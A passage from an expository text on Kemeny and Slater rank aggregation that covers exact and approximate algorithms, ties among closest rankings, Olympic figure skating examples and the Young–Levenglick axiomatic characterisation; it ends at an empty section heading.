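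The simplest step is to split the alternatives into components. If every member of an upper group beats every member of a lower group, then every closest ranking, under either rule, puts the whole upper group first. Otherwise, some member of the lower group would stand directly above a member of the upper group, and swapping the two would change only their own pair and bring the ranking closer. Each group can therefore be ranked separately, as a smaller problem. Truchon extended this principle to any number of groups in 1998 under the name *extended Condorcet criterion*.

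If some pairs between the groups tie, the swap may leave the distance unchanged. Betzler, Bredereck and Niedermeier point out in *Partial Kernelization for Rank Aggregation* that in this case at least one closest ranking respects the split, but others may not. To find an upper group, they start with one alternative and keep adding every alternative that beats a current member. In the five-ballot example, starting with a adds d, which beats a, and then b and c, which beat d. All four alternatives form one component, so the criterion does not help.

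Another simplification, which Conitzer introduced for the Slater rule, does help here. Both b and c lose to a and beat d, always by a margin of 1. When each alternative outside a set has the same margin against every member of the set, at least one closest ranking keeps the set together. Treating b and c as one block leaves a cycle of three, in which a beats the block by a total margin of 2, the block beats d by a total margin of 2, and d beats a by a margin of 3. Reversing either of the majorities with a margin of 2 gives bcda or dabc. Both are Kemeny rankings, but this method misses the third, bdac, which separates b from c.

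Large majorities can also settle the position of an alternative. Suppose every comparison involving alternative a has a majority of at least three-quarters. If u beats a and a beats v, then at most a quarter of voters rank u below a and at most a quarter rank a below v, so at least half rank u above a and a above v. Betzler and colleagues prove that when all of a's majorities are this large, every Kemeny ranking puts a below everything that beats it and above everything it beats.

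They also show that a lower threshold would not work. Suppose 32 voters submit xyzw, 36 submit zwxy and 32 submit yzwx. Every comparison involving x is 68 to 32, and x beats y. Yet the only Kemeny ranking, yzwx, puts y above x. It reverses only that majority, which has a margin of 36, whereas the next closest ranking, zwxy, reverses two majorities with margins of 28 each. Adding alternatives next to z and w extends the example to any share below three-quarters.

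More recent methods work on one pair at a time. In the five-ballot example, d beats a by a margin of 3. If a closest ranking put a above d, moving a to just below d would reduce its total distance from the ballots by 3 and add back at most 2, since a beats b and c by only 1 each. The new ranking would be closer, so every Kemeny ranking puts d above a.

Milosz and Hamel turned this argument into a general rule in 2020, and Phung and Hamel strengthened it in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (2025). To test whether x must stand above y, they consider any ranking with y above x, which can be repaired by moving y down to just below x or moving x up to just above y. If the margin of x over y exceeds a weighted average of the net disagreement that the two moves add on other pairs, at least one of the moves brings the ranking closer to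 the votes. Each pair settled this way limits which alternatives can stand between other pairs, so repeating the test can settle more.

On the five ballots, the rule also puts b above c. Moving c down might increase the distance by 1 because of d, and moving b up might increase it by 1 because of a, but in each case the other move reduces it by 1, so the average change is 0. The two settled pairs reduce the 24 rankings to 6. All three Kemeny rankings agree only on these two pairs, so no valid rule of this kind could settle more.

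### Solving what remains

The standard way to solve the remaining problem exactly is an *integer programme*, a set of linear equations and inequalities whose variables must be whole numbers. Each ordered pair of alternatives has a variable, which is 1 if the ranking puts the first above the second and 0 otherwise. The programme minimises the total number of contradicted votes subject to two kinds of constraint:

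- for each pair, x(a,b) + x(b,a) = 1, so that exactly one of the two is above the other;
- for each three alternatives, x(a,b) + x(b,c) + x(c,a) ≥ 1.

If the second sum were 0, the solution would put b above a, c above b and a above c, which is a cycle. Applying this constraint in both directions around every triple rules out all three-cycles, and a tournament without three-cycles has no cycles at all. With 100 alternatives, there are 4,950 pairs and 323,400 triangle constraints.

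Solvers usually begin by allowing the variables to be fractions between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy. The resulting total is a lower bound on the distance of any ranking, and if all the variables are whole numbers, they describe a closest ranking. Otherwise the solver picks a variable and examines the cases where it is 0 and where it is 1.

*Branch and bound* can also work directly on rankings, building them from the top and abandoning any beginning that cannot lead to a closest one. On the five ballots, suppose the search has already found *bcda*, with a distance of 13. Any ranking that begins with *a* reverses the arrow from *d* to *a*, so its distance is at least 14, and the search can discard all six such rankings without completing any. When the voters largely agree, this method examines few beginnings, but in the worst case it examines nearly all.

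Computing time depends as much on how closely the rankings agree as on the size of the problem. Betzler and colleagues collected results for 37 search terms from four web search engines and found exact Kemeny rankings for some lists of more than 100 results within milliseconds, mainly because the lists split into small components. Ali and Meila (2011), in *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking*, tested a much harder case, with 100 nearly random ballots on only 50 alternatives. Their integer programme took about 20 seconds on an eight-core machine.

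Phung and Hamel tested their method on an ordinary laptop, using real rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. They used ballots without ties on at least 20 alternatives, and left out elections that split into components of one or two alternatives. The method solved all but four of more than 5,300 elections within a limit of 300 seconds each. For one large group of elections, with 81 to 120 alternatives, it took about a tenth of a second on average, compared with about five seconds for a commercial solver whose only preprocessing was to split the alternatives into components. In one of the harder groups, with 356 alternatives on average, the method took about three and a half seconds.

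Their artificial elections show that such methods stop working when the ballots are nearly random. Each election has ten voters and 500 alternatives, and a parameter sets how closely the ballots cluster around a common ranking, from 0 for identical ballots to 1 for random ones. At 0.85, the largest component after splitting by majorities alone has about 206 alternatives on average, and the pairwise rules reduce it to about 39. At 0.95, the rules still settle about 95 per cent of all pairs, but the largest component contains nearly all 500 alternatives.

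### Approximate rankings

When an exact solution takes too long, a faster algorithm may still guarantee a limit on the total distance of its ranking. An algorithm has an *approximation factor* of 2 if that distance is never more than twice the minimum. The table shows the results of four fast methods on the five ballots, for which the minimum distance is 13. A method may leave ties that can be broken in several ways.

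| Method | How it ranks | Factor | Distance on the five ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footrule | minimises the total change in positions | 2 | 13 or 14 |
| Pivoting | sorts the alternatives around a random one | 2, on average | 13 or 14 |
| Copeland | counts pairwise victories | 4 | 14 to 16 |
| Borda | adds up points for positions | 5 | 13 to 15 |

The footrule distance between two rankings is the sum, over all alternatives, of how many places each one moves. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) uses the fact that this distance is always between one and two times the Kendall tau distance. A ranking with the smallest total footrule distance to the voters' rankings therefore has a Kendall tau total at most twice the minimum, because its Kendall tau total is no larger than its footrule total, which is no larger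 than that of a Kemeny ranking. Finding this ranking is easy because the footrule distance an alternative adds in a given position does not depend on where the others go, so it only requires matching alternatives to positions.

Pivoting adapts the sorting method QuickSort. It picks an alternative at random, places the alternatives that beat it above it and those it beats below it, and then orders each part the same way. On the five ballots, starting with a gives dabc and starting with d gives bcda, which are both Kemeny rankings. Starting with b or c gives abcd, at distance 14.

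In theory, much better approximations are possible. The approximation scheme that Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy described in 2007 can find a ranking within any fixed factor above 1 of the minimum, such as 1.01, in polynomial time. But the running time rises steeply as the permitted error shrinks, and Betzler and colleagues call the scheme impractical.

These factors guarantee very little when the voters disagree. In the running example, the rankings furthest from the ballots are the reverses of the closest ones, at a distance of 30 − 13 = 17. Every ranking is therefore within a factor of 1.31 of the minimum, and a guarantee of 2 excludes none. Most of the total distance is disagreement that no ranking can avoid. Counting only the margins of the reversed arrows, abcd scores 3 instead of 2, which is 50 per cent more, although its total distance is only about 8 per cent larger.

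Ali and Meila compared 104 methods and combinations on 49 sets of ballots. The Borda ranking was very fast and never more than 2.5 per cent above the minimum. Local search, which moves one alternative at a time to a better position until no move helps, was slower but much more accurate. For web search results, with about 315 alternatives per query, it came within 0.05 per cent of the minimum on average and was 100 to 1,000 times faster than the integer programme.

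A ranking with only a small error in distance can still misplace an important alternative. The Kemeny and Slater rules always rank a Condorcet winner first, but the Borda and footrule methods may not. Splitting the alternatives into components before applying Borda or footrule prevents this, because a Condorcet winner always forms its own component at the top.

### Special cases with fast exact algorithms

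Two results from 2026 give fast exact algorithms for tournaments that contain cycles but have a special structure. Song, Yang and Zang (2026), in *Tournament Ranking*, use the fact that a collection of cycles can be used to prove that a ranking is closest. In the running example, the cycles a, b, d and a, c, d share only the arrow from d to a, and every ranking must reverse at least one arrow in each cycle. Reversing the shared arrow adds its margin of 3 to the total, while reversing a separate arrow in each cycle adds at least 1 per cycle, so every ranking reverses margins that total at least 2. The three Kemeny rankings have a total of exactly 2.

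In some tournaments no such proof exists, because the best collection of cycles gives a bound below the true minimum. Chen and colleagues had earlier shown that a tournament always has a proof, whatever its margins, exactly when it avoids four structures. Every tournament on five or fewer alternatives avoids them. Song and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a minimum feedback arc set in any tournament that does. Its running time grows with the ninth power of the number of alternatives, which is efficient in theory but slow for long lists.

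In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) found a case that can be solved with little more than sorting. Each pair has a probability that one alternative should precede the other, and the penalty for reversing the pair is the logarithm of the odds instead of a margin. Their method applies when each alternative has a point (x, y) in the plane such that the weight of i over j equals x(i)y(j) − y(i)x(j). One adds up all the points, then lists the alternatives anticlockwise by angle, starting from the direction opposite their sum.

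In one published example, the points are A = (4, −3), B = (1, 3), C = (−3, −4) and D = (0, 2). Their sum is (2, −2), so the starting direction is (−2, 2), and going counterclockwise from there gives C, A, B, D. This is an exact Kemeny ranking even though A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Slater rule would return A, B, D, C.

The method works because the arrows from the origin to the points, joined end to end with the starting direction, form a closed polygon. The polygon's area measures how well the ranking agrees with the weights, and it is largest when the sides are in order of angle. With 18 alternatives and the points already given, sorting was more than 8,000 times faster than the exact method that works through all sets of alternatives.

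Few sets of weights have exactly this form. For four alternatives, the weights must satisfy w(a,b)w(c,d) − w(a,c)w(b,d) + w(a,d)w(b,c) = 0, but the margins of the five ballots give 1 − 1 − 3 = −3. Liu and colleagues therefore also apply the method to the nearest weights that do fit. They prove that the loss in log-likelihood, their measure of agreement, is at most the sum of the changes to the weights. If this sum is smaller than the gap between the best and second-best rankings for the fitted weights, the best one is also the only optimum for the original weights.

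## How often several rankings tie as closest, and how many

The five ballots have three Kemeny rankings because three pairs of reversals share the smallest total margin. A tie can also arise when the voters split evenly on some pair of alternatives, or when a single cycle has several arrows tied for weakest.

### Evenly split pairs

If as many voters prefer x to y as prefer y to x, the pair adds the same amount to every ranking's distance, so it doesn't affect which rankings are closest. With only two voters, every pair they disagree about is tied in this way. Madarasi notes that the Kemeny rankings are then exactly those that keep all the voters' agreements.

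If only the first and third of the five voters take part, the ballots are abcd and bdac. Both put a above c, b above c and b above d, and they disagree on the other three pairs. Five rankings keep the three agreements: abcd, abdc, bacd, badc and bdac. Each has a total distance of 3, one for each disputed pair.

Hudry, Leclerc and colleagues (2004), in *Médianes métriques et latticielles*, count the ties when the result may be any collection of pairwise preferences, even one with cycles. Each evenly split comparison then doubles the number of closest results. In the two-voter case, the three disputed pairs give eight closest results, of which five are the rankings above and three contain cycles. An odd number of voters whose ballots have no ties cannot split evenly, so there is exactly one closest result. With such ballots, rankings can therefore tie only because the result must not contain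 a cycle.

An even split over one pair can still leave a single closest ranking. If two voters submit abc, one bca and one cab, the four split 2 to 2 over a and c. But a beats b and b beats c, each by 3 to 1, and only abc agrees with both majorities.

An odd number of voters can also split evenly if their ballots contain ties. Muravyov, Baranov and Emelyanova (2019), in *How to transform all multiple solutions of the Kemeny Ranking Problem*, give an example with three voters and three alternatives. The first voter ranks a and c equal, above b. The second ranks c first, with a and b equal below it. The third ranks b and c equal, above a. Alternative c comes first, but one voter prefers a to b and another prefers b to a, so the rankings cab and cba tie as closest.

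### Equal margins in one cycle

The Kemeny rule breaks a cycle of three by reversing the arrow with the smallest margin. If several arrows share the smallest margin, reversing any one of them gives a Kemeny ranking. In all three electorates below, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

| Ballots | Margin of a over b | Margin of b over c | Margin of c over a | Kemeny rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
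| abc, bca, cab | 1 | 1 | 1 | abc, bca, cab |
| two abc, two cab, one bca | 3 | 1 | 1 | abc, cab |
| three abc, two cab, two bca | 3 | 3 | 1 | abc |

The Slater rule returns all three rankings, abc, bca and cab, for every row.

### Several equally cheap sets of reversals

With more alternatives, cycles can overlap, and a tie can involve more than the weakest majorities. Suppose three more voters join the original five, with the ballots abcd, bcda and dabc. The majorities for d over a and for b over c are now 6 to 2, and the other four are 5 to 3. The ranking abcd reverses only the majority for d over a, which has a margin of 4. The rankings dabc, bdac and bcda each reverse two of the smaller majorities, whose margins also total 4, so abcd joins them in a four-way tie.

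*Aggregation of Rankings in Figure Skating* (Truchon, 2004) gives an example with seven judges and six skaters, A to F. The original ballots produce a single Kemeny ranking, EABCDF. After three judges revise their ballots, mainly by moving B from first place to third, six rankings tie: EADFBC, EADBCF, EABCDF, DFEABC, DEAFBC and DEABCF. Two majorities then have a margin of 5 and the other 13 have a margin of 1. Each of the six rankings reverses a different set of five majorities with a margin of 1.

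For a fixed number of alternatives, Kemeny ties usually become rarer as the number of voters grows, because the margins can take more values and two different sets of reversals are less likely to have exactly the same total margin. Copying every ballot ten times does not have this effect, since it multiplies all the margins by ten and leaves the tied set unchanged. Slater ties do not become rarer in this way, because the rule counts reversed majorities and ignores their margins. When three alternatives form a cycle, three rankings tie however many people vote.

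### When only one ranking is closest

If an odd number of voters submit ballots without ties and the majorities form no cycle, then the ranking that agrees with every majority is the only closest one under either rule, because any other ranking contradicts at least one majority.

Some kinds of preferences guarantee that no cycle forms. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the alternatives can be placed on a line, such as from left to right in politics, so that every voter likes them less the further they are from that voter's favourite on either side. Preferences are *single-crossing* if the voters can be lined up so that, for every pair of alternatives, the supporters of one are all at one end and the supporters of the other are all at the other end. *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2023) notes that in both cases the Kemeny ranking is unique when the number of voters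 is odd. In the single-crossing case, it is the ballot of the voter in the middle of the line, because that voter agrees with the majority on every pair.

Majorities of more than two-thirds of the voters on every pair (Madarasi's condition) also rule out cycles, whatever the preferences look like. A ballot can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle of three, so at least one of those majorities has no more than two-thirds of the votes. The condition therefore rules out cycles of three, and without those there can be no cycle of four or more.

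The condition also works when the number of voters is even, because it rules out 50–50 splits. It requires at least 3 votes out of 4, 4 out of 5, 7 out of 9 or 67 out of 100. Exactly two-thirds is not enough, as the three-voter cycle shows.

Few real electorates are likely to meet this condition on every pair, but the closest ranking is often unique even when the condition fails. For example, the seven ballots in the last row of the table above produce a cycle, yet only one ranking is closest to them.

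### Components and the 2002 Olympic short programme

Each component can be ranked separately, so any closest ranking of one can be combined with any closest ranking of another. The total number of closest rankings is therefore the product of the numbers for each component.

Truchon applies the Kemeny rule to the judges' rankings of the 27 skaters in the women's short programme at the 2002 Winter Olympics. The judges gave marks, but the sport's rules at that time used the marks only to obtain each judge's ranking and then combined the rankings. Eighteen of the skaters each form a component of their own, so their places are fixed. The other nine are in two cycles.

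The larger cycle has six skaters: F beat G, G beat H, H beat I, I beat J, J beat K, and K beat F. There are 720 ways to order six skaters. Truchon first discards every order in which some skater stands directly below one whom she beat, since swapping the two would bring the order closer to the votes. That leaves 31 orders, and four of them tie with 80 pairwise judgements each in their favour. These are the places the six skaters would take in the full ranking:

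| Order | F | G | H | I | J | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGHIJK | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| FIGHJK | 6 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| FGHJKI | 6 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| FGHKIJ | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 9 |

Skater F is sixth in all four, although a majority of judges placed K above her. Skater I is seventh, ninth, tenth or eleventh. Truchon points out that entry to later competitions may depend on finishing in the first ten or so. The tie depends on exact equalities. For instance, moving I from below H to above G overrides H's majority over I but respects I's majority over G, and the two margins are equal. Two other orders, GJFHKI and GHJFKI, each have 79 judgements in their favour and put F third and fourth in the group, respectively.

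In the smaller cycle, T beat V, V beat U, and U beat T. The majority for T over V was the largest, so the Kemeny rule reverses one of the other two, which gives either UTV or TVU. The larger group has four possible orders, so the competition has 4 × 2 = 8 Kemeny rankings. Of the 27 skaters, 19 have the same place in all eight.

### Cycles in 30 competitions

Truchon looked for cycles in 30 Olympic figure skating competitions, the short and free programmes of the men's, women's and pairs events in 1976, 1988, 1992, 1994 and 2002. There were 19 cycles in 12 of the competitions, and the longest involved nine skaters. Seven of the cycles consist entirely of strict majorities. In the others, at least two neighbours are exactly level, which can happen even with nine judges because a judge could give two skaters the same rank. One cycle lies inside another, so there are 18 separate groups of skaters.

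Truchon had not expected so many cycles. In the theoretical models that Gehrlein surveys, nine voters have a 6 to 17 per cent chance of producing a cycle on three alternatives, but these models assume that opinions are balanced among all the alternatives. Judges who watch the same performances and apply the same criteria should agree much more, and so produce fewer cycles. Most of the cycles involve skaters in the middle of the field. None of them prevented a Condorcet winner, although in each of two free programmes two skaters tied for that position.

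The number of cycles can differ from the number of ties, because a cycle with unequal margins can have a single Kemeny ranking, and two skaters can tie without any cycle if the judges split evenly between them. Truchon also compares the Kemeny results with those of the rule that the International Skating Union used until 1998. Where the older rule separated skaters, the Kemeny rule left them tied for first place in two competitions, for second in one and for third in four.

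### How large a tied set can get

Three voters are enough to produce very large tied sets, because the numbers of closest orders in separate components multiply. Suppose the alternatives form groups of three, all three voters rank the groups in the same order, and within each group their ballots are abc, bca and cab. Each group has three closest orders, so k groups have 3ᵏ closest rankings, which is 243 for 15 alternatives and 59,049 for 30.

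Even splits can produce far larger sets. If two voters submit opposite ballots, every pair is split evenly and every ranking is a Kemeny ranking, so 15 alternatives have about 1.3 trillion. *Dealing with chaotic results of Kemeny ranking determination* (Muravyov, 2014) reports that the number of Kemeny rankings can exceed ten million with only four ballots and 15 alternatives when ballots may contain ties, and cites this as evidence that the Kemeny rule is an unstable way to measure a group's opinion. *Multiple solutions of an exact algorithm for determination of all Kemeny rankings* (Muravyov and Tarakanov, 2011) had already reported extremely large tied sets in experiments with four ballots and 15 to 20 alternatives.

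Four is a particularly bad number of ballots for this purpose because it often splits evenly. If four people rank the alternatives at random and without ties, each pair has a 3 in 8 chance of splitting 2 to 2. With 15 alternatives there are 105 pairs, so about 39 would have no arrow on average. With three or five such ballots, every pair would have an arrow.

For the Slater rule, the number of closest rankings depends only on the tournament. A *Hamiltonian path* in a tournament is an ordering of all the alternatives in which each one beats the next. Every Slater ranking is such a path, by the same argument Truchon used to discard most of the 720 orders. The five-ballot tournament has five Hamiltonian paths, which are abcd, bcda, bdac, cdab and dabc. One is the Slater ranking, and three are the Kemeny rankings.

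Charon and Hudry, in *Slater orders and Hamiltonian paths of tournaments* (2000), use this to bound the largest number of Slater rankings that a tournament of a given size can have. The largest number of Hamiltonian paths is an upper bound, and specially constructed tournaments give a lower bound. The upper bound grows very quickly. If the directions of the arrows are random, any given order of m alternatives is a Hamiltonian path with probability 1/2ᵐ⁻¹, so a tournament has m!/2ᵐ⁻¹ such paths on average. For 15 alternatives the average is about 80 million, and the maximum is at least that large. The groups of three above give only 243 Slater rankings, so these two simple calculations leave a wide gap between the bounds.

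A user who cannot list the whole tied set can ask for part of it. *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* describes algorithms that take a number r and return r different Kemeny rankings, or all of them if there are fewer than r.

### How far apart tied rankings can be

The rankings in a large tied set may differ less than those in a small one. In the running example, dabc and bcda put four of the six pairs in opposite order, and alternative a is second in one and last in the other. In Truchon's seven-judge example, EABCDF and DFEABC disagree on eight of the 15 pairs, and F is last in one and second in the other. The eight tied rankings of the 2002 short programme are much closer, with no two disagreeing on more than six of the 351 pairs.

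A ranking and its exact reverse can tie as closest only if every pair of candidates splits evenly. A ranking's score is the sum of the margins of the majorities it reverses, and the closest rankings have the lowest score. Each majority is reversed in exactly one of the two rankings, so their scores add up to the total of all the margins, and if they tie, each score is half of it. Half the total is also the average score over all rankings. If the lowest score equals the average, all rankings have the same score. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes its score by their margin, so every margin must be 0. An odd number of voters with strict ballots can't split a pair evenly, so two opposite rankings can never both be closest.

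*Diversity in Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2021) describes a method for finding a chosen number of rankings that are as far apart as possible, with Kemeny scores all within a set amount of the minimum. The method can also check whether a given number of different Kemeny rankings exist.

### How hard it is to answer questions about ties

A user who has found one closest ranking may want to know whether others exist, or whether every closest ranking puts x above y. The user can find out by using an exact solver, such as the integer programme, to recompute the minimum distance with an extra constraint.

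| Question | Test | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Is this ranking closest? | Compare its distance with the minimum | coNP-complete |
| Is it the only closest ranking? | For each pair of neighbours in it, force the opposite order and see whether the minimum rises every time | coNP-complete |
| Is x above y in some closest ranking? | Force x above y and see whether the minimum stays the same | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
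| Is x above y in every closest ranking? | Force y above x and see whether the minimum rises | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |

The uniqueness test works because any other ranking must reverse at least one pair of neighbours in the ranking being tested. For bcda in the running example, forcing c above b raises the minimum distance from 13 to 14, but forcing d above c leaves it at 13, so another ranking ties with bcda. A ranking of 27 skaters needs at most 26 such tests.

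A problem is in *coNP* if every "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check. One can show that a ranking is not closest by giving a closer one, and that it is not the only closest ranking by giving another that is at least as close. No similarly short proof of a "yes" answer is known in general. *Complete* means that the problem is as hard as any other in its class.

Questions about the order of two alternatives x and y are probably harder, because they compare the minimum distance over all rankings with the minimum over rankings that put x above y. For every possible distance, one can ask whether some ranking achieves it, and whether some ranking with x above y does. Each question is in NP, and one can ask all of them at once. Θ₂ᵖ is the class of problems that a fast algorithm could solve with one such batch of NP questions. Asking whether an alternative comes first in some closest ranking,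 or in all of them, is equally hard.

Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel proved the result for first place, and Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved that recognising a closest ranking is coNP-complete. Madarasi showed that all of these questions remain this hard for three voters who split 2 to 1 on every pair, so they are equally hard for the Slater rule.

One step in Madarasi's proofs for four voters turns the question of whether a given ranking is among the closest into whether it is the only closest one. With m alternatives, the step multiplies every margin by m + 1, then adds an arrow of weight 1 from each alternative in the given ranking to the next. Every other ranking reverses at least one added arrow, so the given ranking becomes closer than any it tied with. The added arrows weigh only m − 1 in total, which is too little to make up for even one unit of the original margins, since each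 unit now weighs m + 1. The given ranking is therefore the only closest one in the new problem exactly when it was among the closest in the old one.

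## Why the Kemeny rule returns a set, and what a single answer costs

The five ballots have three Kemeny rankings, dabc, bdac and bcda. The tie follows from properties that are attractive in themselves, though someone who needs one ranking may see it as a defect. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, proved that among all rules that take a group's ballots and return one or more rankings, only Kemeny's combines three of these properties: neutrality, reinforcement and a version of Condorcet's principle.

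### The three properties

*Neutrality* means treating all alternatives alike. If every voter swaps a and b on the ballot, the rule must return the same rankings as before, but with a and b swapped.

*Reinforcement* requires that if two groups vote separately and their results share any rankings, the merged group must return exactly those rankings. Suppose two new voters submit bcda and bdac. Their closest rankings are bcda, bdca and bdac. Of these, only bcda and bdac are in the original five voters' tied set, so the seven voters together must return exactly those two. The Kemeny rule does this. Among the seven, b beats everyone, and the others form a cycle in which a beats c by 1, c beats d by 1 and d beats a by 5. Reversing the majority for a over c gives bcda, and reversing the majority for c over d gives bdac.

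Young and Levenglick's *Condorcet property* is about neighbours in a returned ranking, and it has two clauses:

- The majority clause: if a majority prefers x to y, no returned ranking has y directly above x.
- The even-split clause: if the voters split evenly between x and y, and the rule returns a ranking with x directly above y, it must also return that ranking with x and y swapped.

The majority clause still allows an alternative to rank above one that beats it, as long as others come between them. For example, the ranking dabc puts d above b with a between them, although b beats d. But nothing can rank directly above a Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet winner always comes first. The Kemeny rule satisfies both clauses because swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes its total distance only by the margin between those two.

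Other rules have some of these properties. Ranking by Borda points is neutral and reinforcing, but it can put a Condorcet winner below another alternative. The Slater rule is neutral and has the Condorcet property, but it isn't reinforcing. If one voter submits abc, two submit bca and two submit cab, the majorities form a cycle and the Slater rule returns abc, bca and cab. If a sixth voter submits abc, the rule applied to that ballot alone returns only abc. Reinforcement then requires the rule to return only abc for all six voters, but their majorities form the same cycle, so it again returns all three rankings.

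### Why reinforcement leads to a sum over voters

The Kemeny rule is reinforcing because a ranking's total distance to a merged group is the sum of its total distances to the two parts. A ranking that is closest to both parts has the smallest possible sum, and any other ranking with the same sum must also be closest to both.

Lang and colleagues point out that this argument works for every rule that minimises a sum of distances, but not for rules that minimise the largest distance to any voter. Suppose two voters submit abc and cba. The other four rankings tie under the largest-distance rule, since each is at most 2 from either voter. A third voter then submits bac, one of the four. If the argument held, the rule would return only bac for the three voters, but acb and bca are also at most 2 from every voter, so it returns a three-way tie.

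The harder half of the theorem is that no other rule has all three properties. The first step is to show that the result can depend only on the margins. Suppose groups P and Q have the same margins, and a group R has exactly the opposite ones. Merging R with either P or Q leaves every pair evenly split. The even-split clause then makes the rule return every ranking, since swaps of neighbours lead from any ranking to any other. By reinforcement, adding the merged group of Q and R to P leaves P's result unchanged, and adding the merged group of P and R to Q leaves Q's result unchanged. Both additions produce the same set of voters, so P and Q must have the same result. Anonymity therefore follows from the other properties and doesn't need to be assumed.

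In the second step, each table of margins is a point in a space with one dimension per pair of alternatives. By reinforcement, if the rule returns a ranking r at two points, it also returns r at their sum. The region where it returns r is therefore convex (it has no dents), and a flat boundary separates it from the region of any other ranking. A weighted sum of the margins determines which side of the boundary a point lies on. Each ballot adds a fixed amount to each margin, so choosing between two rankings amounts to adding up one score per voter.

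The Condorcet property then determines the weights, which are those of the Kemeny rule. For two rankings whose regions adjoin, pairs that both rankings put in the same order get no weight, and pairs they put in opposite orders all get the same weight.

If the Condorcet property is not required, other scores are possible. Kemeny's 1959 article also proposed minimising the sum of squared distances, and Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024) show in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* that this rule is neutral and reinforcing too. If six voters submit abc and four submit cba, the Kemeny rule returns abc. The squared rule returns acb and bac, each with a sum of 22, compared with 36 for abc. The ranking bac puts b directly above a, although voters prefer a to b by 6 to 4.

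Lederer and colleagues replace the Condorcet property with proportionality, which requires that when voters fall into only two camps, the result sides with each camp on a share of the disputed pairs that matches its size. In their example, a traveller wants a list of hotels based 60 per cent on price, 30 per cent on reviews and 10 per cent on location. The Kemeny rule ranks the hotels by price alone, because price has more than half the weight. Whether a majority should decide the whole ranking depends on what the ballots represent.

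### Rankings can be reinforcing, but winners cannot

Reinforcement could also apply to winners, so that if two groups elect the same alternative, the merged group should elect it too. Young and Levenglick proved that no rule can both satisfy this condition and always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists.

Suppose a rule elects a, perhaps tied with others, from the ballots abc, bca and cab. (The argument is the same if it elects b or c.) It must then also elect a from two copies of these ballots. Seven more voters submit acb four times and cab three times, which makes a their Condorcet winner. The rule should therefore elect a from all 13 ballots. But c beats a by 7 to 6 and b by 9 to 4, so c is the Condorcet winner.

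The Kemeny rule returns abc, bca and cab for the first six voters and acb for the other seven. No ranking appears in both results, so reinforcement for rankings doesn't constrain the result for the merged group. Each group has a Kemeny ranking with a first, but the merged group returns only cab. The guarantee that reinforcement gives for whole rankings is therefore lost when only the first place is used. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, found that with three alternatives the conflict is unavoidable with eight or more voters, while some rules avoid it with seven or fewer.

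### How the properties produce a tie

The three properties can force a tie without our computing any distances. For example, the Kemeny rule returns both abc and cab for the five ballots abc, abc, cab, cab and bca. We can split these ballots into two groups.

The first group has the ballots abc, bca and cab. The majority clause excludes acb, cba and bac, since each ranks an alternative directly above one that beat it. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a turns each ballot into another of the three, so the set of ballots stays the same. By neutrality, the rule must therefore return all three of these rankings or none of them. It must return at least one ranking, so it returns all three.

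The second group has the ballots abc and cab. Both voters prefer a to b, and they split evenly on c against a and on c against b. The majority clause excludes bac and cba, which have b directly above a. It also excludes bca, since returning bca would require returning cba under the even-split clause. The remaining rankings, abc, acb and cab, differ only in the position of c, so the rule must return all of them.

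The results for the two groups have abc and cab in common, so by reinforcement the rule must return both for the five voters together. A rule that returns only one of them must lack at least one of the properties.

### What the even-split clause assumes

The even-split clause narrows the choice of rule more than the majority clause does. Young and Levenglick show that a neutral, reinforcing rule must be one of three if it satisfies even a weaker form of the even-split clause, which applies only to alternatives that split evenly with all the others. The three are the Kemeny rule, the Kemeny rule with every result reversed, and the rule that always returns every ranking. The majority clause eliminates the last two.

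If we drop the even-split clause, a rule can shrink the tied set. For example, it can find the Kemeny rankings and then keep only those with the smallest sum of squared distances. On the five running ballots the sums are 39 for dabc and 47 for each of the other two, so this rule returns only dabc. It is neutral, and it is reinforcing because both steps add up scores over voters. It also satisfies the majority clause, since it returns only Kemeny rankings.

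Choosing the Kemeny ranking with the smallest sum of squared distances to the votes violates the even-split clause. If two voters submit abc and bca, the Kemeny rankings are abc, bac and bca, and their sums of squared distances are 4, 2 and 4. The rule returns only bac, but the voters split evenly over a and b, so the clause requires it to return abc as well.

The disagreement is about whether ballots contain any useful information beyond the pair counts. Together, the even-split clause and reinforcement imply that they do not. Someone who thinks it matters how far apart a voter placed two alternatives, or how a ranking's disagreements are spread across voters, has reason to reject the clause and can still keep neutrality and reinforcement.

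### Removing the first or last alternative

Young proved a second characterisation in 1988, which Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022) describe in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*. The Kemeny rule is the only anonymous, neutral and reinforcing rule that respects unanimous preferences and has *local independence*, meaning that removing the alternative ranked first or last leaves the order of the others unchanged.

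One of the three Kemeny rankings in the running example is bdac. If b withdraws, bdac becomes dac, which is one of the two Kemeny rankings of the other three alternatives, along with cda. But when an alternative in the middle withdraws, the remaining order may not be a Kemeny ranking. If d withdraws, bdac becomes bac, but the only Kemeny ranking of a, b and c is abc.

The rule has this property because the comparisons with b add the same number of disagreements whatever the order below it, so a closer order of the other alternatives would also make the whole ranking closer. A hiring committee whose first choice declines the job can therefore move down its list without ranking the candidates again.

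A stronger version of independence requires that removing any alternative never changes the order of the others. Arrow's theorem shows that every rule that satisfies this version and respects unanimous preferences follows one voter. Boehmer and colleagues list rules that satisfy half of the local version. Rules that repeatedly pick a winner by points and remove it preserve the order of the rest when the top alternative is removed. Rules that repeatedly eliminate a loser, such as instant-runoff voting, preserve it when the bottom alternative is removed. Ranking by a single count of Borda points satisfies neither half.

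### Why no fair rule always gives one ranking

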